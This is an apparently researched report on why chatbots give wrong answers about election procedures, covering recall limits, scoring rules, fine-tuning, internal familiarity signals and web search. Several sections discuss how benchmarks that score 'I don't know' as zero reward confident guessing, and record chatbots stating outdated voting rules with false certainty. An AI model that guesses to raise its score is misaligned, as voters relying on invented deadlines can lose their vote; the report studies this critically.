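Researchers disagree about how much larger models will help. Calderon and colleagues classed 85% of facts as not stored in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and 23% in the one with 27 billion, but the larger model could not recall many of the newly stored facts. Zhang and colleagues found that common facts overshadow rare ones more in larger models, in tests of models with up to 13 billion weights. Both results can hold if a larger model stores the rare rule but also has a stronger tendency to produce the common one. Neither study shows whether that tendency persists in today's largest models.

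Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue more pessimistically, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that arbitrary facts require a prohibitive number of training examples. Their estimate looks too high for facts that the training text always states correctly, since a perfect memoriser would need to see each only once. The estimate is more plausible for rules on which official pages contradict one another.

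Findings also differ on how much rarity affects recall once a fact is stored. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) reports only a weak link between a subject's popularity and errors of this kind, whereas Calderon and colleagues found a 21-percentage-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro. The two studies used different models and tests of what a model has stored, so they don't settle the question.

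The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger. Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found were stored but not directly recalled, but at most 20% of the facts that were not stored.

Reasoning can help a model answer a question like the year of an award, even though there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes in *Thinking to Recall*. One is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of this filler.

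The other cause is that related facts help the model retrieve the right one. The model gave the wrong name when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, but got it right when it listed the earlier kings first.

This can also go wrong, because the model may invent the related facts. On the same set of hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right final answer 41.4% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. A model reasoning about La Paz County may have few correct local facts to start from, so I expect less benefit there than on questions about kings.

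Better training could increase the benefit. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning models do not do their best reasoning on recall questions by default, and that rewarding correct answers during training improves this reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only the attempts whose reasoning contained facts that a search-based checker had confirmed would raise accuracy on the hard questions from 27.9% to 31.3%.

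## Why the model answers when it does not know

A model that never stored a county's deadline, or can't recall it, could answer that it doesn't know. Base models seldom do. Post-training is supposed to change this, but assistants still guess, partly because of how developers grade them.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model is 10% sure of a deadline, naming it earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that under such grading abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. They compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. The grading also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, so "a few days after the election; ask your county recorder" would probably score zero, the same as an invented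 date.

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 voting questions correctly. For the remaining 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets three right. The model that guesses scores 73 against 70 and ranks higher, although it gave 27 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older benchmarks that still feature heavily in rankings.

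A benchmark can affect how a model behaves if developers use its scores to choose between versions of the model, or use the same grading as a reward in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives an example of the second. When developers train a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, any response without the right number earns zero. The training therefore reinforces lucky guesses but never an honest "I can't solve this".

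### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for wrong answers. Say a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p then scores on average

p − (1 − p) × k

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, the tester sets k = t/(1 − t), because k/(1 + k) then works out to exactly t.

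Now take a model that is 60% sure that a Maricopa voter's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature is Sunday 8 November.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At t = 0.75, answering ten questions like this would add six points for the six right answers and subtract twelve for the four wrong ones. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) At t = 0.9, the four wrong answers would subtract 36 points.

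The right confidence threshold for answering a question about a voting deadline depends on how much harm an error does. A voter who hears "I don't know" has to spend a few minutes calling the county, while one who is given too late a date may lose the chance to vote. That would justify a threshold well above 0.9, at least for errors that make the deadline too late. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to fit the penalty for wrong answers to the harm in each case. They suggest stating a threshold in each question's instructions instead, even a fairly arbitrary one, so that the model can adjust. Without a stated threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on the penalty.

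Experimental evidence indicates that models respond to such rewards. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on trivia and multiple-choice questions under two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often under the scheme where abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained more often under the one where abstaining carried no penalty. By the same algebra as above, answering under the second scheme is worthwhile only above 60% confidence.

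This shows that rewards *can* produce guessing. It is harder to say how much of the guessing in commercial assistants they cause, because outsiders can't see most of the rewards that developers use.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

The examples used in post-training may also encourage guessing. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a question about the opening hours of the La Paz County recorder's office and the correct answer. If the model had already learned the hours, the example trains it to use information it has learned, but if it hadn't, the example may train it to state some hours confidently whenever somebody asks.

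Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done almost no harm. If they continued until the model had learned them all, it got worse at answering questions it used to get right. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of questions about facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning at the early stopping point, and 55.8%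 at the end. Errors also increased on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers not based on its own knowledge.

Kang and colleagues found something similar for questions the model had never been able to answer. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on correct answers to every trivia question, including the unfamiliar ones, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. For a second copy, they replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it abstained on unfamiliar test questions. A third copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and its abstentions were unrelated to whether it could answer the question. To teach a model to abstain when it should, the training data therefore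 has to pair "I don't know" with questions that the model can't answer.

Later evidence counts against the habit explanation, at least for the facts that models forget. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on newer models. A small Qwen model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. If the model were picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, both sets should have done similar damage. But learning a million places with realistic names cut accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while learning a million with random identifiers cut it by at most 4. After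 learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones about similar names. They reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model whenever its outputs drifted from those of an earlier copy of itself. On more ordinary fine-tuning data, 15,000 examples of instructions and responses, the loss was 7.4 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it.

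These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the model used to know. Kang and colleagues' comparison covers questions the model could never answer, and there the examples clearly affected whether it guessed. Both problems could affect answers about election rules. County names resemble one another and often recur from state to state, so a developer who fine-tuned a model on new rules for some counties might damage what it knew about others. None of these studies tested this.

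### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Researchers have found internal signals that help models abstain on the right questions, but the signals respond to names.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to follow the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. It reports that one group of features, active by default, pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer. When a question mentions somebody the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature becomes active and suppresses this group, so the model answers. A made-up person called Michael Batkin doesn't activate that feature, and the model declines.

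The researchers then manually switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, and Claude fairly consistently said that he plays chess.

The same error can happen without any intervention. When somebody asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same request about a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress "can't answer", even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

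This evidence is detailed, but it covers few prompts and one model. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers often had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to change an answer.

Related work on other models supports the finding. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched the model's internal state for directions (roughly, combinations of activity that rise and fall together) that separated the two groups. The best directions separated known from unknown entities across all four types.

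Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, the model refused to answer almost all of them. Removing that direction greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the "known" direction reduced them slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The researchers had found these directions in the base model, which suggests that post-training connects refusal to a signal that pretraining has already produced.

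Developers don't always train a model to refuse when it detects an unfamiliar name. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found signals that separated real from invented names in every model family tested, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, refused questions without special treatment. Adjusting a familiarity signal at one layer of that model raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100% on well-known names and lowered it from 73% to 0% on unknown ones. A model can therefore contain a usable signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer, if it was never trained to act on it.

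### A famous county and an obscure rule

None of these studies tested questions about election rules, so applying their findings to elections is an inference. Maricopa County appears often in election news, and "Arizona" is even more familiar. If those names activate a "known entity" signal, they could suppress "can't answer" even when the model never learned the answer, such as which documents a voter needs to replace a damaged mail ballot. Ferrando and colleagues measured their signal at the last token of the name. It shows whether the model can recall facts about the entity, but it is weak evidence of whether the model knows the particular fact a voter wants.

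*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish models, supports the distinction. It found that a model's familiarity with an entity was separate from the reliability of its facts about that entity.

Errors about popular subjects are also more likely to build on a real association with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted a Llama 3 model's answers into correct ones, errors built on such an association, and errors with no such basis. Errors built on a real association made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Total errors were still more common for the least popular subjects, at 95% of answers against 48%. A model should therefore give fewer wrong answers about a famous county, but more of them should contain something true of the county, which makes them harder to spot.

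A model's confidence may not help a voter tell right answers from wrong ones. In multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how popular the chosen name was, while accuracy fell from 45% when models chose the least popular names to 3% when they chose the most popular. When the right answer was "none of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The size of the drop in accuracy must depend partly on which wrong options a test offers.

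There is also evidence that models don't simply favour the more famous name. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models questions that compared two scientists, and found fewer hallucinations when the wrong scientist was more famous. But those questions required a choice between two names, whereas the inference about Maricopa concerns whether the model answers at all.

A tester could check the inference by asking about the same obscure procedure in Maricopa County, a little-known Arizona county and an invented county. If familiarity makes the model less likely to decline, it should decline least often for Maricopa. Leaving "Arizona" out of some questions would help show whether the state's name has the same effect.

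### Questions about things that do not exist

Testing how models behave on rare facts is hard because the tester has to find reliable answers to compare against. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid this by asking about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names and terms to make 62,411 new ones, and threw out any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. One invented name is the "Polish Amarante municipal election". Any response that answers instead of abstaining counts as a hallucination.

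The wording of the question strongly affected how often the models hallucinated. Across the six models that took the full test, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when the question asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% when it asked what the thing meant. Newer commercial models show the same gap. On a sample of invented technical terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on 6% of questions about existence and 42% of questions about meaning.

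Voters' questions usually assume that the form or procedure they ask about exists. Someone who has heard a rumour about a notarised cure form will ask where to send it, but rarely whether it exists.

Hallucination rates differed widely between models. Averaged over all question types, the rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 73.3% for Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Larger models did not always hallucinate less. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights invented meanings for 51% of the sampled terms, compared with 26% for the smaller Llama. Specialised training gave mixed results. A medical version of Gemma did much better than the general model on invented medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the model it was based on.

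Reasoning models can sometimes recall a stored fact by working towards it, but they did badly when there was no fact to recall. They often recognised that a term didn't exist when asked directly, but explained it at length when the question assumed it did. More reasoning didn't make this worse. The open model gpt-oss-20b invented meanings less often at its medium reasoning setting (41%) than at its low one (55%).

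Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real concepts, some with at least 500 appearances in the document collection and others with no more than 15. Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with those on rare ones (0.777) but only weakly with those on common ones (0.306). A model that readily explains an invented election procedure is therefore likely to attempt an answer about an obscure real one. The correlation doesn't show how often that answer would be wrong, since the model may know the real procedure.

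A model can mislead even when it declines to answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models declined to answer and found false information about something related in 11 of them. A chatbot could tell a voter that it has no record of a form and then invent the procedure that supposedly replaced it.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Some tests of factual knowledge now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects that include law and health. Models answer without search and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

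At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

Newer models have replaced those, but the launch results show how much a ranking depends on the penalty. The table converts the published rates for three of the models into results per 100 questions. The last row applies the penalty of 3 from the voting example, a penalty that AA-Omniscience doesn't use.

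| Per 100 questions | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 39 | 36 | 16 |
| Wrong | 49 | 31 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly right | 12 | 33 | 62 |
| Score with no penalty | 39 | 36 | 16 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −10 | 5 | −6 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −109 | −58 | −50 |

Each model comes first under one of the three scoring rules. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest correct answers, but it also made the fewest errors, so it does best when the penalty for errors is high. The last row is somewhat unfair to all three models because their instructions didn't include the three-point penalty for errors, and they might have abstained more if it had been included.

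A single score can also hide why a model did well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model released in November 2026, therefore reports accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately for AA-Omniscience. Beam's developers also trained the model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. This training made up about 3% of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

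### What abstention costs

The usual objection to having a model abstain when it does not know is that people want answers. The Beam paper acknowledges that too much abstention "produces a safe but unhelpful model".

Gekhman and colleagues measured the trade-off in 2024. They fine-tuned two versions of PaLM 2-S on the same set of questions, half of which were unknown to the model. They trained the first on the correct answers to all the questions, and the second on "I don't know" for the unknown half. The first version answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The second answered 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36 and wrong answers from 57 to about 22, so the second version lost roughly one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. By the scoring rule above, that trade is worthwhile if an error does more than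 about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Those results came from short trivia questions and an older model, and the trade-off will differ for other questions and models. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of their apparent caution was just a general tendency to abstain.

When a model withholds an answer about voting, how much a voter loses depends on what it withholds. If it declines to discuss elections at all, voters lose answers that it would almost always get right, such as the date of the general election, and they may turn to a worse source. If it gives the date, explains what curing a ballot means and withholds only the deadline it is unsure of, a voter who can reach the county recorder loses very little. A voter who asks at 4 p.m. on the last Sunday, an hour before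 the deadline, loses more, because a correct answer could have saved the vote and the office may not answer the phone.

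## Why procedural details are especially exposed

Even when there is plenty of official text about them, voting procedures are harder for a language model than most of the facts researchers have used to study recall, because the correct answer can vary. The identity of Nepal's tenth king never changes, but the deadline for fixing a ballot envelope can differ from one election to the next and may also depend on which mistake the voter made.

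*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six chatbots with web search in June 2026 on voters' questions about ten states. The researchers asked each chatbot every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 12 answers per question. On four questions, at least seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate. These questions concerned Arizona's deadline for curing a mismatched signature, the documents a Minnesota voter needs for an absentee ballot, mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots, and Ohio voters who hadn't updated their address in time. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results are a better guide to where chatbots fail than to how often they fail.

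### Old rules that stay online

Arizona had made its temporary switch from five business days to five calendar days more than two years earlier. Even so, seven of the 12 answers contained an error, and every chatbot except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline at least once.

The old deadline persists partly because official pages still give it, including the code section itself. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2022/S.B. 1425*, dated May 2026, also gives the statutory deadline as the fifth business day and omits the override. It records that a committee removed changes to the cure period from the 2026 bill. The mistaken seven-day deadline in the House summary probably comes from a provision that the committee had already removed.

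Other websites repeat the old rule. Gerard's fact-check, *Are voters allowed to fix ballot signature discrepancies after Election Day*, gives five business days and lists the code section among its sources. A careful reader who followed the link would find the same rule there.

The old rule is also due to return after the 2026 elections, because the 2024 act made some of its changes temporary, which Votebeat (2024) reported was key to winning votes for it. Unless the legislature acts again, pages that were wrong in November 2026 because they still gave the old rule will then be correct. Anyone who had updated a page or corrected a model's answer to match the temporary rule would have to undo the change.

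Election dates have the same problem. Arizona's 2026 primary was due on 4 August until the legislature moved it to 21 July. Yuma County gave the old date on a page for candidates, probably written before the change, since it lists official signature requirements as expected in mid-January 2026. When de la Fuente and colleagues tested Meta's Muse Spark in June, it still gave 4 August, so a voter who relied on it would have missed the primary by two weeks.

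The outdated answer does a different kind of harm in Minnesota, where an absentee voter needs a witness to sign the envelope. The witness used to have to be a registered Minnesota voter, a notary or someone with the authority to administer oaths. Now any US citizen aged 18 or over can be a witness, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Vote early by mail*. The chatbots often gave the old rule. Anyone who qualified under that rule still qualifies, so a voter who follows it can cast a valid ballot. But it harms voters who live with an unregistered adult citizen and, not knowing that person can be their witness, go looking for a notary or give up.

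The Minnesota change also has two dates. In *Minnesota Alliance for Retired Americans Educational Fund, et al., vs. Steve Simon*, the state supreme court's opinion on the witness requirement, Hudson (2026) explains that the legislature amended the rule in May 2024, but only for elections whose absentee voting period began in 2025 or later. So the old rule still applied to the presidential election of November 2024. A model that had learned only that Minnesota changed its law in 2024 could have given the new rule for that election.

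### Rules that courts change

The Minnesota court upheld the witness requirement in August 2026, so nothing changed for voters. In Pennsylvania, however, a court changed the rule for mail ballots. The state had told counties to reject ballots that arrived on time but had a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope. On 26 August 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, ruled this unconstitutional, according to Democracy Docket, a website that follows voting lawsuits. Counties could no longer reject a ballot for that reason alone.

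Each of the six chatbots wrongly told voters, in at least one language, that a date error alone could get a ballot rejected. A court ruling doesn't change the statute's text, so a page that quotes the statute can still show a date requirement without mentioning that the penalty no longer applies. To answer correctly, a model has to combine the statute with a later document from a different institution.

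That later document may not be the last word. The full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, although six judges disagreed, as the dissent by Phipps (2025), in *Eakin v. Adams County Board of Elections*, records. The state and the Republican National Committee then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pennsylvania, Petitioner v. Bette Eakin, et al* (2026) gives 11 February 2026 as the date of the state's petition. (Democracy Docket gives 18 February, a small example of how details drift between an official record and the pages that summarise it.)

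Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court signals it will hear high-stakes case on Pennsylvania mail ballots* reported signs that the justices would take the case, but agreeing to hear an appeal doesn't by itself suspend the ruling under appeal. The Third Circuit's decision therefore also governed the November 2026 election unless the Supreme Court intervened first. A voter or a chatbot would have to check the docket to find out whether it had.

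Courts can also change the expected rules twice within weeks. In August 2026, less than three months before the midterms, the Supreme Court let the Trump administration go ahead with parts of an executive order on mail voting (WHYY, *‘Pre-election chaos’*, 2026). By 15 September, the court had blocked the order for the 2026 election (Nissenbaum, *Supreme Court blocks Trump mail ballot order for 2026 election*, 2026). The 7–2 decision left existing procedures in place (6abc, *Supreme Court decision keeps mail-in voting as Pennsylvania officials push voter registration*, 2026). A chatbot that relied on an accurate article from August could have told voters in October to expect changes that the court had since blocked.

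### Rules that depend on the voter

In the Ohio question, a voter who had missed the deadline for changing their address asked whether they could still vote. Seven of the 12 answers were inaccurate or outdated. De la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots often gave wrong instructions about which polling place to use, and overstated the consequences for a provisional ballot cast at the wrong one.

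Arizona's law on the same situation shows how many details a correct answer can require. Under a section that the Legislature amended in 2026, people who moved within the same county without updating their registration can still vote. They must go to the polling place for their new address, bring identification with their name and full new address, and confirm the address in writing. They then cast a provisional ballot. Officials have seven calendar days after a federal general election to check whether the person has already voted. If so, they leave the ballot unopened.

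"Yes, you can still vote" is therefore a correct answer for some people who have moved, but it would send many of them to the wrong place or without the right documents. This section also doesn't cover moves from another county. A chatbot that doesn't know where the voter used to live has to ask or explain each case.

The chatbots often did neither. De la Fuente and colleagues describe a recurring "false certainty", in which models gave definite answers without warning the voter that the answer depended on circumstances or on a recent change. Tests that give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail would encourage such answers, although the study didn't look into the cause.

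Better models may help more with conditions than with outdated pages. Across all the Ohio questions, model accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%. In Arizona the gap was only 23 percentage points, and no model scored above 70%. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute Arizona's narrow gap to the trouble every model had finding current sources, and Ohio's wide gap to differences in ability. This is plausible but far from certain, because each model's score for a state rests on 15 questions, asked once in each language.

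### Details that come out only when someone asks

A chatbot can leave out a detail that it is able to supply. Utah asks mail voters to fill in a four-digit identification field. In 2026, a ballot without the digits can still count, because officials can verify the voter's signature instead.

When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers (83%) mentioned the signature fallback. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail in Utah. Of the 36 answers to those questions, nine mentioned the four digits, and only four (11% of the 36) also explained the fallback.

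The 27 answers that never mentioned the digits probably did little harm, since a ballot without them could still count. The five that gave the requirement without the fallback are more worrying, because a voter who had already mailed a ballot with the field empty could conclude that it would not count.

One possible reason for the difference is that a broad question has many relevant details, which may not all fit in the answer. Another is that a broad question leads to a broad web search, which returns general guides that may not cover the exception. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

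Pennsylvania's results fit the same pattern. All six chatbots made errors on the question about whether officials notify voters of mistakes on their ballots. A question that asked directly what happens to a voter who forgets the date was not among the four with the most errors. Asking about a specific rule seems to help, but voters can only do that if they know the rule exists.

### Dates that change after training

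Sometimes the right answer doesn't exist yet when developers collect the training text. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) gives the example of France's snap parliamentary election, which was called in the summer of 2024, after the training text for the company's Claude model had ended in April. Better storage or recall of facts could not have given the model the new date.

Anthropic responded by making the cutoff date clearer in a website banner and in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The company reports that this helped users understand the model's limits, but gives no figures.

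Even a model with correct information about its cutoff must still account for the possibility that something has changed since. A changed election date is harder to detect than an election that a user mentions but the training data doesn't, because the training data already contains a plausible date and no obvious reason to doubt it. France's 2024 parliamentary election, for example, had not been due until 2027.

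Web search can supply a new date, but the model also has to keep track of which year it is. In the June 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro had web search available but treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses and gave election dates from 2024 15 times.

### How small error rates add up

A voter often needs several details to be right at once. If an answer needs *n* details, each independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *pⁿ*. Arizona's rule for people who have moved contains about eight details: the limit to moves within the county, the polling place, the name and the address on the identification, the written confirmation, the provisional ballot, the check for an earlier vote, and the seven days allowed for that check. If each has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right only about 66% of the time.

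| Details needed | Each 95% reliable | Each 98% reliable | Each 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| 8 | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| 12 | 54% | 78% | 89% |

For an eight-detail answer to be entirely right 95% of the time, each detail would have to be about 99.4% reliable.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, though. A chatbot tends to get several details wrong together if it uses an outdated page or the wrong year, and to get them all right if it has found the current page.

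At 95% reliability, 100 answers with eight details each contain 40 wrong details on average, however the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, they affect about 34 answers. If they always occur together, five answers are entirely wrong and the other 95 are completely right. If no answer contains more than one error, 40 answers contain an error. The independent figure of 34 is therefore close to the worst case of 40, and the true share of flawless answers is probably higher than 66%.

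The calculation also assumes that every detail is equally reliable. A model is much more likely to know that Arizona allows voting by mail than to know the cure deadline, and one unreliable detail can cause more wrong answers than all the others combined. If seven details are each right 99.5% of the time and an eighth is right 60% of the time, the whole answer is right only 58% of the time, even though the average reliability is almost 95%. Not every error causes someone to lose their vote, however. An incomplete list of accepted identification does not harm a voter whose driving licence is on it.

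### Why a wrong detail looks right

Official instructions follow standard forms. The City of Buhl's *How to vote by absentee ballot* (2017), an instruction sheet on the Minnesota city's website, asks for an ID number and a witness. The newer sheet from the Minnesota Secretary of State asks for the same, and both say the witness can be a spouse or relative, a notary, or a person with the authority to administer oaths. The important difference is that the old sheet requires an ordinary witness to be registered to vote in Minnesota, while the new one requires the witness to be an adult US citizen.

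A language model can learn the wording that election rules share across jurisdictions from many pages, but it must learn any phrase specific to one jurisdiction from pages about that jurisdiction. If it gets that phrase wrong, perhaps because a more common rule has overshadowed the correct one, the rest of the answer is still accurate and reads just as well. A voter therefore can't tell from the quality of the writing whether the one detail that matters is correct.

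Voters can spot some errors. In two responses, Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November 2026, a Wednesday, and a voter who knew that federal general elections fall on a Tuesday could have noticed. But "five business days" doesn't look wrong, because it is a normal length for a cure period, and a voter who checks the state code will find that figure there.

Asking a second chatbot is also a weak check, because chatbots draw on many of the same pages. If two chatbots were each wrong 5% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one question in 400. But in June 2026, five of the six gave Arizona voters the same outdated deadline.

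## What web search adds and where it fails

The five chatbots that gave Arizona's old deadline in June 2026 all had web search available. Search can supply a rule that changed after training or that the model never learned, but it takes several steps. The model has to start a search and write a query. A search engine ranks pages, and software passes text from the top results to the model. The model then reads that text, combines it with what it learned in training and writes an answer, usually with links. A mistake at one step often does no harm if many pages give the right rule, but any mistake can lose the rule if only one page gives it.

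### Deciding whether to search

Chatbots do not always search the web before answering. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of how often the company's Claude models searched when asked about the US midterms. The test used more than 200 questions, each worded three ways, on subjects such as candidates, election dates and voting procedures. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models relied on their weights.

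Those rates may overstate how often models search when voters ask everyday questions. The three sample questions that Anthropic published all mention the 2026 midterms, which strongly suggests that the answer is recent. Someone who asks how long they have to fix a signature gives no such hint. The test also measured only whether the model searched, not whether it answered correctly. When de la Fuente and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 with search switched on, about a third of its English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong.

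Answers written without a search are probably worse. When a chatbot cited no sources, de la Fuente and colleagues rated only a third of its answers complete, and fewer than one in ten of its Spanish answers. They think the chatbot had probably not searched in these cases.

This is a correlation, though, and search may explain only part of it. A weaker model may both search less and answer worse. Chatbots also gave less complete answers in Spanish overall, so if more of the uncited answers were in Spanish, that alone would lower their score. A chatbot can also search without citing anything, so some uncited answers may still have relied on it. A fairer test would ask the same model the same questions with and without search.

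Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, ran that comparison on general-knowledge questions. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. Some of those asked about the future or assumed something false. Others, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", left out necessary information, in this case whether Georgia meant the state or the country. The right response to all of these was to express doubt, ask for clarification or decline. In the main experiment, the models searched a copy of Wikipedia.

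| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model held back | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Questions with missing information on which it held back | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search helped when there was an answer to find but did harm when there wasn't. The last row is the most worrying for voters, because their questions often leave out details that affect the answer. For example, "How long do I have to fix my mail ballot?" omits the state, the mistake and the type of election. The chatbot should ask for these details, but a search will nearly always find a deadline for somewhere, and the chatbot may give that instead.

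Searching more did not solve the problem. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, most of its gain in accuracy came from the first search, and it stopped improving after about seven. It also declined to answer less and less often as it searched more. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to decline a question after a run of answerable ones, so a voter who starts with easy questions may get a less cautious answer to a hard one.

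### Finding the one good page

A model turns the user's question into search terms, and it can miss the right page by leaving out the county or adding the wrong year. DeepSeek V4 Pro often treated the current election cycle as 2025 and may have searched for that year, which would have returned older pages, but the study does not report its queries. Even a precise query can miss the right page. The Arizona Secretary of State's notice about the Sunday deadline concerned the July primary, so a search about November could rank it below pages that give the old rule for general elections.

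The search engine then has to rank the right page high enough for the model to retrieve it. If nine pages give Arizona's deadline as five business days and only one gives the correct five calendar days, the correct page may not be included in the top five results that a model retrieves.

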